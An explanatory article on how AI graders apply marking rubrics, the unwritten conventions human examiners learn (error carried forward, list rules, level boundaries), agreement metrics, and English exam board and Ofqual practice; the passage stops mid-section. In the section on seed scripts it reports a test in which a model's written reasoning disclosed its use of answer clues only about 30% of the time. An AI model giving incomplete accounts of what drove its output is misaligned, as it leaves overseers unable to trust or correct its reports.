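# What marking rubrics leave unsaid, and how to find it before an AI grader relies on them

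## How an AI grader uses a rubric, and what can be missing from it

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work, with levels or points for each. Exam boards call theirs mark schemes. Rubrics exist so that different markers hold different candidates to the same standard, and for most of their history the markers were people. An AI grader is a language model or classifier that uses a rubric to assign scores. Schools and tutoring firms try AI graders on pupils' answers. AI developers also use them, often calling them "judges", to score the output of other language models in benchmarks and to provide a reward signal in training.

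A rubric contains only some of the rules that experienced markers follow. They learn others in training sessions, from colleagues or from the scripts they mark, and many of these are never written down. An AI grader that has only the rubric must guess these unwritten rules or grade without them.

### What goes in and what comes back

The grader has only its specification to go on, which is the rubric, the instructions, and any model answer or examples. This can be very short. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested how a language model grades school science answers, using a five-part prompt: a line telling the model that it is an expert grader, the question, a reference answer, the student's answer, and an instruction to pick one of five labels (correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant, non-domain) and justify it briefly. In one sample prompt,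 the question is what mitochondria do. The reference answer is that they generate most of the cell's supply of ATP, a source of chemical energy, and the student has written that the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell. The model replies with a label and a sentence or so of reasons.

The prompt contains no guidance on whether "powerhouse of the cell" earns the mark without any mention of ATP. A biology teacher will have a view on this, which will depend on the age of the class and what the lesson covered.

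Other specifications are much fuller. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two settings for marking proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. In the "blind" setting, the grader has only the problem and the candidate's proof, while in the "full" setting it also has a reference solution and a marking scheme that allots points to steps. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that sends each criterion to the model as a separate request. Each criterion has a weight and can be a yes-or-no question, a set of ordered levels or a set of unordered categories. The model returns a verdict with a short explanation, or replies that it cannot assess the criterion. The user can also add past answers with their correct verdicts. On 819 verdicts about university chemistry answers, adding five such examples raised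 accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. Examples can therefore supply information that the criteria lack, though not reliably. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that models produce their explanations after the fact, so an explanation that cites a rule is weak evidence that the rule produced the mark.

Some graders, called decision models, give no explanation and return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on about 5,000 verdicts from public datasets with human ratings. All the graders worked from the same criterion texts, so the study is useful for seeing what such texts leave out.

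### Implicit conventions

An implicit convention is a rule that experienced human markers follow but the specification does not state. A rule can therefore be written in an official glossary and still be implicit for a grader that never receives the glossary. In New South Wales, for instance, the exam authority's list of key words ties "explain" to cause and effect, and a grader without the list will use the word's ordinary sense. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a marking system built around the authority's documents and counts such written standards as the most accessible layer of markers' professional judgement. The less accessible layers are the rules of thumb that come with experience, such as how much evidence is enough, and the meetings at which an institution settles its standard for a whole cohort. The system mainly covers the written layer.

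Conventions also differ in what they govern:

- What counts as equivalent. The model answer to a sum is 0.5 and a pupil writes ½. Markers accept it without a thought.
- How errors propagate. A pupil adds up a shopping bill wrongly, then correctly takes 10% off the wrong total. Under the convention of error carried forward, the second step earns its mark.
- Where levels begin. A story by a ten-year-old has six misspellings, and the marker must know whether that is "some" or "many".
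- How criteria trade off. One cake tastes better and the other looks better. The judges at the village show know that taste comes first; on a score sheet that does not rank the two, a win for either cake is an underdetermined verdict, neither required nor ruled out.
- What is judged across several answers. A pupil leaves out the units in four questions, and the marker takes off one mark for the whole paper, not four.

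Level boundaries cause trouble in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout", through "many", "some" and "minimal", to "few or no". The two trained raters who marked each essay had presumably learned what those words mean in learners' writing, whereas Jev and the three language models had only the words. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these four graders matched the raters' grammar level on between 0.4% and 19.0% of essays, while the raters matched each other on 50.4%. On cohesion, where the level descriptions name identifiable features such as transitional words, the four graders reached 35.8% to 44.6%, against 45.3% for the raters. The two traits differ in more than their wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

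The same study contains a likely case of judgement across answers. One criterion asks whether a chatbot's reply is interesting, in identical words for two collections of dialogues. The four graders' scores were 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters' on the first collection, but only 0.01 to 0.31 below on the second. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters judged interest against the other replies in the same collection. The collections differ in other ways too (replies in the second draw on supplied facts, which the top level mentions), but no grader could have followed a relative standard, because each saw only one dialogue at a time. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of simple AI graders, which mark each answer alone, whereas human markers calibrate on samples, compare borderline cases and revise the rubric when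 unexpected answers turn up. To apply a rule like the one about units, then, a grader needs the rest of the exam paper as well as the written rule.

### What a grader does when the rule is absent

A grader can sometimes apply a rule that nobody gave it. In the shopping bill example, the grader may ignore the convention and mark every line against the model answer. It may supply the convention itself, since its training data presumably included work that teachers had marked that way. Or it may supply a wrong one, such as half credit for everything after the first mistake.

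Graders with identical instructions do in fact go different ways. One criterion in the dialogue data asks whether a reply makes good use of a supplied fact, and in a few dialogues there is no fact, only a placeholder. The criterion is silent about this case. The human raters passed all 18 of the replies concerned. Jev failed 16 of them, the three language models failed 12 or 13 each, and the Decider passed 16. The failing graders had a perfectly literal case: no fact, so no use of a fact. The Decider landed on the raters' practice, and nobody reading the criterion could have predicted which grader would do which. (The 18 replies come from only three dialogues, so the counts say little about how often this happens.)

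*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) shows more clearly that models bring their own standards. It tested language models with either the full rubric or just the names of the traits and a numerical scale. Without the full rubric, the model had to supply its own idea of what a 3 or a 4 looks like. On ELLIPSE, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed better with the human scores without the full rubric, at 0.321 against 0.235 on the agreement measure explained below. On ASAP 2.0, a set of American school essays with one overall score each, the full rubric did better, at 0.601 against 0.533. The model's own standard was therefore closer to the raters' than the rubric text was on ELLIPSE, but not on ASAP 2.0. Part of the ELLIPSE result may be due to overload, since the full rubric there had a paragraph for every level of six traits.

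Xu and colleagues similarly found that a plain prompt to GPT-5 reproduced a tutor's marks more closely than their own rubric-based system did. They attributed this to knowledge inside the model. But the test covered only 37 questions and one tutor, and the plain prompt included five marked examples, from which the model could have learned the tutor's habits.

None of this makes the guess dependable. High agreement on one dataset does not even show whether the grader ignores the unstated rule, knows it or has invented another. Suppose that three scripts in a hundred contain an early slip followed by correct work. A grader that ignores the rule on error carried forward will still match the human mark on the other 97, and if the test sample contains no such script, the test cannot distinguish the three kinds of grader. Sometimes a grader agrees with human ratings because it was trained on ratings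 from the same dataset, and that agreement will not carry over to other data. The Decider agreed better than any of the language models with human ratings of correctness in HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, but its training data included HelpSteer2's ratings.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal exam answers, distinguishes two ways to judge a grader. The first treats it as a predictor of human grades, so agreement with those grades is the whole test. The second comes from examination law, where a grade applies a stated standard and needs a justification. On the second view, it is still a defect if the grader correctly guesses an unwritten convention, because a candidate who appeals has no rule to look up. Only writing the convention into the specification settles which rule the grader ought to apply, whichever model does the grading.

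### Disagreements with other causes

Sometimes an AI grader differs from a human marker because it misreads the answer, not because the rubric omits a convention. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", which should be labelled "irrelevant". The model called it correct or partially correct in 9.6% of cases. In one case it credited the student with explaining that two cups had equal mass because the concentrations were the same, an explanation it had taken from the question and the reference answer. Adding a clause to the rubric would not fix this kind of error. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more basic failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers kept the rubric fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict flipped in only 37.7% of pairs.

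Human markers also disagree when they use the same rules. The two experts who marked the Olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. A grader that copied one expert would therefore disagree with the other on 42% of the proofs. Such disagreements tend to go in both directions, whereas a missing convention usually shifts marks in one direction. On ELLIPSE, for example, 99.5% of Jev's errors were below the human label. Human disagreement also doesn't explain much of the variation in how well models do. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on children's short answers and found that how hard an item was for human scorers had no statistical effect on model performance. Models did worst on some of the items that people found easiest to score.

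A grader may also fail to follow rules that the specification does state. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbering of the levels, keeping each level's description, and converting the resulting scores back to the original scale. A grader that went by the descriptions would give the same marks, apart from its ordinary run-to-run variation. Agreement did not improve in any of 35 combinations of grader and dataset, and the renumbering affected every grader to some degree. The remedy here is a better grader or a different prompt, because the specification already states the rule.

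The causes of an AI grader's low marks are hard to separate afterwards. Rao and Callison-Burch list literal reading, unstated conventions, assumptions that the models share from training, a reluctance to award top levels and disagreement among raters as possible reasons for the low marks in their study, and they concede that their data cannot separate them. They inferred the conventions from the graders' errors, which makes it easy to fit that explanation to the results. It is also hard to reconcile with the Decider's performance. With the same ELLIPSE texts and no examples, one version of the Decider matched the raters' level 51.0% of the time, against 51.4% for the raters themselves, and nothing its makers have disclosed explains how. Two fairly cheap experiments would help. One is to rerun the grading with a sample essay for each level, and the other is to give the texts alone to untrained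 human readers and see whether they also mark low.

### Measuring the disagreement

An invented example shows what the usual measures detect. Ten scripts have human marks of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Grader A marks every script one level lower. Grader B matches the human mark on four scripts, is one level too high on three, and is one level too low on the other three.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
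|---|---|---|
| Marks | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 5, 4, 5 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 40% |
| Offset | −1 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. Grader A's marks do so perfectly, so its correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the grader were three levels too harsh. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that correlation measures association, not agreement. Exact agreement is the share of scripts with identical marks. It is 0 for Grader A, even though the grader puts the scripts in exactly the right order. This measure also treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four.

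The offset is the grader's average mark minus the human average, so Grader A's is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. A uniform shift shows up in the offset, but Grader B's errors cancel, so its offset is 0 even though six of its ten marks are wrong.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance, and squares each difference so that large misses weigh more:

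QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Grader A is off by one on every script, so the observed average squared difference is 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the ten human marks with each of the grader's ten marks. The squared differences over these 100 pairs add up to 310, an average of 3.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68. For Grader B the two averages are 0.6 and 1.9, which again gives about 0.68. The two graders get the same QWK even though adding one level to every mark would correct Grader A and no such adjustment would correct Grader B.

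QWK also depends on how widely the marks are spread. The 3.1 is the sum of the variance of the human marks (1.05), the variance of the grader's marks (1.05) and the square of the offset (1). In a class where half the human marks were 3 and half were 4, each variance would be only 0.25, and the same one-level harshness would give a QWK of 0.33. If nine scripts out of ten deserve a 5 and one deserves a 4, a grader that gives every script a 5 is exactly right 90% of the time but has a QWK of 0. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports agreement within one level alongside QWK for this reason. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives the customary thresholds as 0.70 for acceptable and 0.80 for strong, but these need to be read with the spread in mind.

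Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it calculates the chance level from the pooled marks of all graders. It can therefore handle three or more graders, and scripts that some of them skipped. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values suggest systematic disagreement. Using squared differences, the twenty marks from Grader A and the human marker have an observed disagreement of 1 and an expected disagreement of 2.74, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.74, or 0.63. *Exposía* (2026) cautions that alpha, like kappa, can mislead when most scores are the same.

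The ELLIPSE data include a grader similar to Grader A. Jev's ranking of the essays correlated with the raters' average at 0.48, the same as the correlation between the two raters' rankings, but its exact agreement with the raters was only 13.4%. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every mark from Jev and the three language models, exact agreement rose to between 46.8% and 59.6%, around the 51.4% between the raters. They chose the shift using the same essays they scored it on, which inflates the result. QWK was still lower than the raters' because the graders also used too narrow a range of marks.

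This kind of correction suits a convention that affects every script alike, but it would do harm with error carried forward. If three scripts in a hundred each lose four marks because the grader ignores that rule, the offset is −0.12, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Adding 0.12 to everyone's mark would leave those three candidates almost as badly off as before.

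## How exam boards teach human markers what the mark scheme leaves out

Exam boards had to deal with unwritten conventions long before anyone tried to automate marking. In England, pupils sit GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and each board has a few weeks in summer to get a large group of examiners, many of them working teachers, to apply the same standard. One board, AQA, is responsible for roughly half of the UK's GCSEs and A levels, according to Bimpeh, Hack and colleagues (2019) in the board's research journal, *Inside assessment*.

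A pupil sitting a biology paper gave two correct features of fungal cells, then added two wrong ones that had no bearing on the first two. Morin, Black and colleagues report in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, written for the exams regulator, Ofqual, that some experienced examiners gave the answer two marks and others gave it one.

### Writing the mark scheme

Senior examiners draft the mark scheme along with the questions. Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking* (an Ofqual working paper, January 2026) that English boards write new papers for every session and almost never try the questions on pupils first. The examiners therefore have to anticipate how pupils will answer. For a short question, the scheme usually lists the points that earn marks. For an essay, it describes levels of performance, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it.

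The front pages of a mark scheme give rules for the whole paper. Under Pearson Edexcel's general guidance, for example, examiners reward what candidates have shown they can do and mark crossed-out work unless the candidate has replaced it. AQA's science schemes cover error carried forward and include a rule for lists. When a question asks for a set number of items and the candidate gives too many, each wrong item cancels a right one. A candidate who is asked to name two planets and writes Neptune, Mars and Moon gets one mark out of two.

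If the fungi question asked for two features, the pupil would get no marks under AQA's list rule and both marks under a rule of ignoring wrong material. One of the mark schemes that Morin and colleagues looked at had a third rule, to stop marking after the second item, which would make the pupil's mark depend on the order of the list. Each of these rules is defensible and can be written in one sentence. The scheme for the fungi question had none of them, so examiners decided for themselves.

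An AI grader misses all the rules on the front pages if someone copies only the entry for one question into its prompt.

### Standardisation

After pupils have sat the paper, senior examiners read a sample of real answers and revise the scheme. AQA's published schemes include the amendments from this stage. Much of the work is deciding which answers are equivalent to the specified one. Williamson gives the example of deciding which synonyms to accept. These decisions are usually written down.

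The board then trains everyone else, either at a meeting or through an online exercise. The principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper, has already decided the definitive mark for each answer in a set of scripts. In a typical online system, examiners first mark practice scripts and compare their marks with the definitive ones and the reasons for them. They then mark a few qualification scripts, and the board gives them live work only if their marks are close enough to the definitive ones. Morin and colleagues followed the essentials of this process in their study. The principal examiner compared each examiner's marks with the definitive marks and discussed the differences with them before they could begin.

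Examiners learn from the practice scripts what the mark scheme can only describe loosely. A level description may call for "some" control of sentence structure, and an examiner learns how much "some" is by reading three or four essays that the principal examiner has put at that level.

Boards pass on other conventions by word of mouth, and examiners don't always pick them up. In some English papers, an essay gets one mark for content and a separate one for sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. The two marks are independent, so an essay can be high on one scale and low on the other. But some boards print the two scales side by side, and many examiners conclude that the marks should fall in matching bands. Senior examiners told Morin and colleagues that boards correct this at standardisation "until we're blue in the face". One experienced examiner in the discussion was still unsure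 how far apart the marks could be, and said that a large gap takes some courage. An AI grader given only the same page would have the misleading layout without the spoken correction.

Boards also tell examiners not to compare each answer with the previous one. Morin and colleagues heard several English examiners make that comparison during the meetings. An AI grader that sees one answer at a time has an advantage here, because it has no previous answer to compare.

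### Seed scripts

Boards continue to check examiners during live marking by using seeds, which are answers that a senior examiner or panel has already given a definitive mark. The marking software inserts seeds at random into an examiner's allocation, and the examiner can't tell them from the other answers. According to Bimpeh and colleagues, examiners who fail a set number of seeds have to stop marking. The permitted difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark often depends on how many marks the question carries.

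Seeds show that an examiner has drifted from the standard, but not why. A team leader, who typically supervises six to eight examiners, has to talk to the examiner to find out whether they misread a word or have been cancelling marks because of extra wrong answers.

The number of seeds also limits what they can detect. Bimpeh and colleagues calculated how many seeds a board would need to be confident that an examiner is marking within tolerance, and concluded that 95% to 99% assurance would require impossibly many. A narrower tolerance requires more seeds. Seeds miss a rare convention, such as the rule for lists, unless at least one requires the examiner to apply it.

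### Can words fix a standard?

Boards spend heavily on meetings and example scripts, which suggests that they do not think the wording of the scheme is enough. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. If examiners recognise good essays in a similar way, a description of a good essay will always leave something out.

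The Australian researcher Royce Sadler made a similar argument about marking in a 2009 paper on preset criteria. He argued that no list of criteria, however careful, can settle in advance everything that matters in a complex piece of work. A marker may notice an important quality that is not on the list, or find that a piece does well on every criterion and is still poor as a whole. Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the new criteria need interpreting too. Sadler had earlier proposed that institutions fix standards by combining verbal descriptions with exemplars, which are real pieces of work at an agreed level. The description identifies what to look for in the exemplar, which in turn illustrates what the description means.

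For a paper published in 2011, Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr asked twelve lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while grading. The lecturers tended to form an overall judgement of the work. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them to check or justify a grade they had already reached.

School examiners seem to rely on the scheme more than that. Bimpeh and colleagues describe a study in which 43 participants marked psychology answers while thinking aloud. On the first careful reading of a long answer, participants judged its quality informally. They then evaluated it formally against the mark scheme, and this second step produced the mark. In interviews with five experienced examiners, senior examiners described an "internalised marking schema" that develops over the marking period and lets them work faster. Examiners may therefore consult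 the scheme less later in the period, although the interviews alone cannot establish this.

Williamson helps explain tacit knowledge by drawing on research into how people learn categories. That research distinguishes categories with a rule that is easy to put into words from those that require people to combine many features at once. Marking a short answer against a list of points resembles learning a rule. Placing an essay in the best-fitting level requires combining features, which an examiner has to learn to do. This is harder when the essay carries many marks, because two essays can reach the same total with quite different strengths.

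The opposing view is that most disagreement comes from loose mark schemes, and that boards could remove it by tightening them. Some figures from the psychology study appear to support this. On the short-answer question, 98% of participants' marks were within tolerance of the principal examiner's, compared with 72% on a 12-mark "Discuss" question with a levels-based mark scheme.

The difference is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the scheme. A short-answer question restricts what the pupil can write as well as what the examiner can credit, and a 12-mark question leaves more room for marks to differ. A board that wanted 98% on every question might have to stop setting essays. Morin and colleagues note that extended answers are harder to mark but are generally considered the most valid way to assess higher-order skills.

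### What made answers hard to mark

The study by Morin and colleagues is a better test of the two views because the researchers asked examiners why they had disagreed. Seven groups of experienced examiners took part, four for English language papers and three for biology. The researchers aimed to have a principal examiner and seven team leaders in each group. Every group worked on 100 scripts from summer 2016 that had all been through a review of marking, which a school can request when it believes a mark is wrong.

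After standardisation, each examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed another 50 that still carried the original examiner's marks and notes, judging whether each mark was legitimate or an error. The researchers then selected answers where the marks differed, 64 in biology and 56 in English, and held a one-day meeting with each group to discuss them. They sorted the causes of disagreement into four categories that Black had earlier proposed with Paul Newton. An answer could fall into more than one category.

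| Cause of disagreement | What happens | Biology (64 answers) | English (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | The examiner breaks a rule of the scheme or of the marking process | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | The examiner misreads or overlooks something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | The pupil's meaning is unclear | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | The scheme does not settle what the answer is worth | 15 | 48 |

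The fungi answer is a case of definitional uncertainty. Another biology answer mixed correct statements about the nitrogen cycle with statements that contradicted them. One examiner said it might earn six marks if you ignored the errors, while another put it at two if you penalised them all.

In English, the gaps in the schemes were more varied. The spelling levels ran from easy words to hard ones, so they didn't cover pupils who spelled difficult words correctly and easy ones wrongly. Pupils describing a school event they would organise made implausible promises, such as that Rod Stewart would attend or that £500 would give a small city clean water. Examiners did not know whether implausibility should count against writing that was meant to persuade. The general guidance was to mark positively and ignore irrelevant material, which conflicted with the requirement that top-level answers be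 consistently focused on the question.

The biology results give only limited support to the view that mark schemes should be tighter. A sentence in the scheme about extra wrong features would have settled how to mark the fungi answer, and Morin and colleagues recommend more guidance on answers that mix right and wrong. But definitional uncertainty affected only 15 of the 64 biology answers. In 21 cases, an examiner gave a mark that the scheme clearly ruled out, and more rules would not obviously prevent that.

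The most common difficulty in biology was working out what the pupil meant. One pupil wrote "mindset" where the scheme had "psychological effects", and the answer could get two marks or four depending on whether the examiner accepted the word. A board can add "mindset" to the scheme at standardisation if someone spots it in time, but it can't do the same for a run-on sentence in which any of three substances might be the one that travels to the liver.

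The results also fit poorly with the tacit-knowledge account, because these examiners still disagreed after years of shared practice and after just working through standardisation scripts together. In the English meetings, some of the apparent agreement may have been deference. The principal examiner had the final say on the correct reading of an answer, and senior colleagues were often reluctant to reveal their own marks unless these were close to the principal examiner's, whereas biology examiners were happy to defend different marks. When examiners in an English team converge, they may have learned to judge answers as the principal examiner does, or only to give the marks the principal examiner wants.

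These counts don't measure how common disagreement is in ordinary marking. The scripts came from reviews, so they were probably harder than average, and the researchers chose the answers with the most informative patterns of disagreement. The examiners' explanations are also less reliable than their marks. Examiners did not always remember what mark they had given, so some were guessing at their own reasons or at other people's. They had more time to read in the meetings than when marking, and the study's software had no annotation tool, which probably mattered most for long English answers.

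The study supports a distinction between conventions that nobody has written down and conventions that nobody can fully write down. Examiners can state a rule about surplus wrong features when asked. It is much harder to state how good an uneven essay must be to reach the fourth level, so a board needs exemplars for that and should still expect some disagreement.

### When the marker is a program

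An AI grader given only the published scheme gets what standardisation added to the text, such as new synonyms, but none of the discussion. A board could give the grader something like the practice scripts by putting the definitive marks and the principal examiner's comments into the prompt. But as the chemistry results in the previous section showed, adding examples can make some correct verdicts wrong.

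The grader also can't ask a question unless someone builds a way for it to. A human examiner who meets an overlong list for the first time can ask a team leader, and the answer may reach the whole team. A program that has to return a number will return one, using whatever rule it happens to apply. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, raised a similar worry in a 2026 speech. He warned that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, particularly in cases nobody anticipated. Software can let the grader reply that it can't assess a criterion and pass the student's answer to a person, but that helps only when the grader detects that a rule is missing.

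Experienced examiners also remember how the board treated a similar question two years ago and which misreadings come up every summer. A language model's training data may include old papers and mark schemes, but its users cannot check which ones, or whether the model applies them to the right board. A board could instead train a model on examiners' past marks, but Williamson warns that this model would capture the examiners' standard at one moment, and the board would then apply it to pupils in later years, when the standard may have changed.

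Seeding does carry over to programs, but the conversation after a failed seed does not. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, imagine an examiner who oversees an AI grader and sees it give wrong marks on seed scripts. The overseer could not rely on the model's own account of its reasons. They cite a test by the AI developer Anthropic in which researchers gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet clues to the answers. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning disclosed its use of the clue only about 30% of the time. (That model dates from early 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones.)

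Morley and Walland may be overstating the contrast when they argue that human explanations are much more trustworthy because examiners work within a system of training, shared practice and accountability. Williamson notes that people can't give complete and faithful accounts of their own decisions either, and the examiners in the hard-to-mark study were sometimes reconstructing their reasons. The conversation with the team leader does reliably provide a chance to state the rule and see whether the next few scripts are marked correctly.

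A board can do something similar with a program. It can add the missing rule to the specification, run the grader again on every seed and then re-mark all the live scripts. This is much easier than recalling thousands of scripts from human examiners to apply one new rule. Some language models give the same answer different marks on different runs, so a single pass through the seeds is not enough.

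### What Ofqual allows

Ofqual wrote to exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require a human judgement in marking, and that it considered the risks of bias, inaccuracy and opacity unacceptable. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person". Under that definition, even an AI grader that reproduced every convention could not mark alone.

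The regulator's position has not softened much since. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post that accompanied Williamson's paper, describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training examiners and checking their work. Unwritten conventions matter in those roles too. If a board uses an AI grader to flag suspicious marks but the grader hasn't been given the list rule, it will flag examiners who apply the rule correctly and miss those who forget it.

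Williamson does not rule out AI marking in future, if there is evidence about the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question. Showing that AI marks agree with human marks would not be enough by itself. She expects the case to be easier to make where a test repeatedly sets similar tasks to similar candidates, because the developer can realistically gather the evidence. New Zealand's qualifications authority already uses automated scoring for the writing test that counts towards its school certificate.

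English schools have more latitude with coursework, which pupils' own teachers often mark. A summary of guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest boards, already told schools in May 2025 to ensure that teachers did not rely solely on AI for marking, which implies that teachers could use it as an aid. The summary survives in a school's copy, Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025).

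That permission became controversial in November 2026. *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's account of a Mail on Sunday story, quotes Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school. He objected that teachers could put pupils' work into general chatbots such as ChatGPT with no training and no evidence that these tools mark fairly. The JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, according to *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics.

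All these rules rely on a person to check the AI's mark. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from another awarding organisation, NCFE, requires assessors to review AI output critically and holds them fully accountable for the final mark. But Williamson cites research that people can be worse at checking a task than at doing it themselves, particularly when most of what they check is correct. An AI grader that lacks one rarely needed convention produces this kind of work, with mostly correct marks and an occasional wrong one.

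## Partial credit in physics answers and mathematical proofs

Error carried forward is the convention of crediting correct work built on an earlier mistake. It matters most in calculations, where a slip in the first line can change every number after it.

Suppose a physics question describes a 2 kg trolley that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds. Part (a) asks for its final speed, and part (b) asks for its final kinetic energy. Each part has one mark for the method and one for the answer. The correct answers are 12 m/s and 144 J. In part (a), a candidate writes 3 × 4 = 15. In part (b), the candidate uses the right formula, ½mv², with 15 m/s and gets 225 J.

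| | Correct | Candidate | Literal marking | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) method | 3 × 4 | 3 × 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (a) answer | 12 m/s | 15 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| (b) method | ½ × 2 × 12² | ½ × 2 × 15² | 1 | 1 |
| (b) answer | 144 J | 225 J | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The mark scheme doesn't list 225 J. To award the last mark, a grader has to find the original mistake, redo part (b) with 15 in place of 12, and compare the candidate's answer with the result.

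Exam boards limit carried credit. AQA's science mark schemes allow it mainly in calculations and use "ecf" to show where it applies. The mathematics mark schemes of the International Baccalaureate, a diploma for school leavers, are more detailed. After an error within one part of a question, a candidate can still earn method marks in that part, but not answer marks that depend on the error. Examiners give fewer marks if the error makes the rest of the question much simpler, and no answer mark for an impossible value, such as a probability above 1.

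Applying these limits also takes judgement. If the candidate had subtracted instead of multiplying, the speed would be 4 − 3 = 1 m/s and the kinetic energy 1 J. Because 1 squared is 1, an examiner who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the candidate remembered to square the speed.

### Credit that the human marker withheld

An AI grader that lacks the rule might mark too harshly, as in the literal column above. In recent studies, though, the more striking failures occur when the grader is too lenient and carries errors forward where the human marker would not.

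In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on handwritten solutions to undergraduate physics problems at University College London. They prepared perfect solutions, to check that the models could read the handwriting, and others containing common misconceptions. ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro read the images directly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used text that a separate tool had extracted. Each model received the problem, the solution and the mark scheme, with a prompt to act as a physics professor and give a whole number of marks and some general feedback.

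The four image-reading models gave almost exactly the human marks on perfect solutions. Their errors were much larger on imperfect ones, where they tended to mark slightly too generously. ChatGPT-4o, the oldest model, was the most accurate of all on perfect solutions, so a test using only those would have favoured it, even though it was the least accurate of the four on imperfect ones.

In the study's related test on typed answers, the models marked 54 answers written by ChatGPT-4o, three for each of 18 questions. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's mark and the human's, was 7.6% of the available marks for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 9.2% for ChatGPT-5.1, 9.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 12.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

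One of the handwritten answers shows how carried credit can go wrong. An electromagnetism problem gave the distance between two plates as 0.15 m, but the student used 0.16 m to calculate the electric field and the acceleration it would cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the wrong distance as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 out of 5, reasoning that the wrong distance invalidated both results.

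If the student found the field by dividing the voltage by the distance, the miscopied figure made the answer about 6% too small but did not change the method. Many school examiners would probably be lenient about such a slip, and Gemini's mark may be closer to their practice than the human marker's. Donaldson and colleagues say that other human markers might have used different criteria.

The paper's description of the prompt does not mention carried errors. Unless the mark scheme covered them, Gemini applied error carried forward without being told to, and the human marker made an exception that was not in Gemini's instructions. The specification needed a clause on whether the rule covers numbers copied wrongly from the question. An instruction to apply the rule would not have helped, because Gemini was already applying it.

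Other answers in the study left less room for disagreement. In a problem on special relativity, a student worked out the momentum of two particles in one frame of reference but did not attempt to convert it to the other, so there was no later work to credit. Every model gave the answer 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part.

Applying the convention also requires the grader to do the physics, since it must recalculate from the student's wrong value. Donaldson and colleagues found that models which solved more text-based problems made smaller grading errors on the imperfect scripts, with a correlation of −0.68. With only a handful of models, this is weak evidence, but the direction makes sense.

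### The same problem in school mathematics

For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 real exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Experts marked every answer step by step. Four language models then marked the same answers, using the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric.

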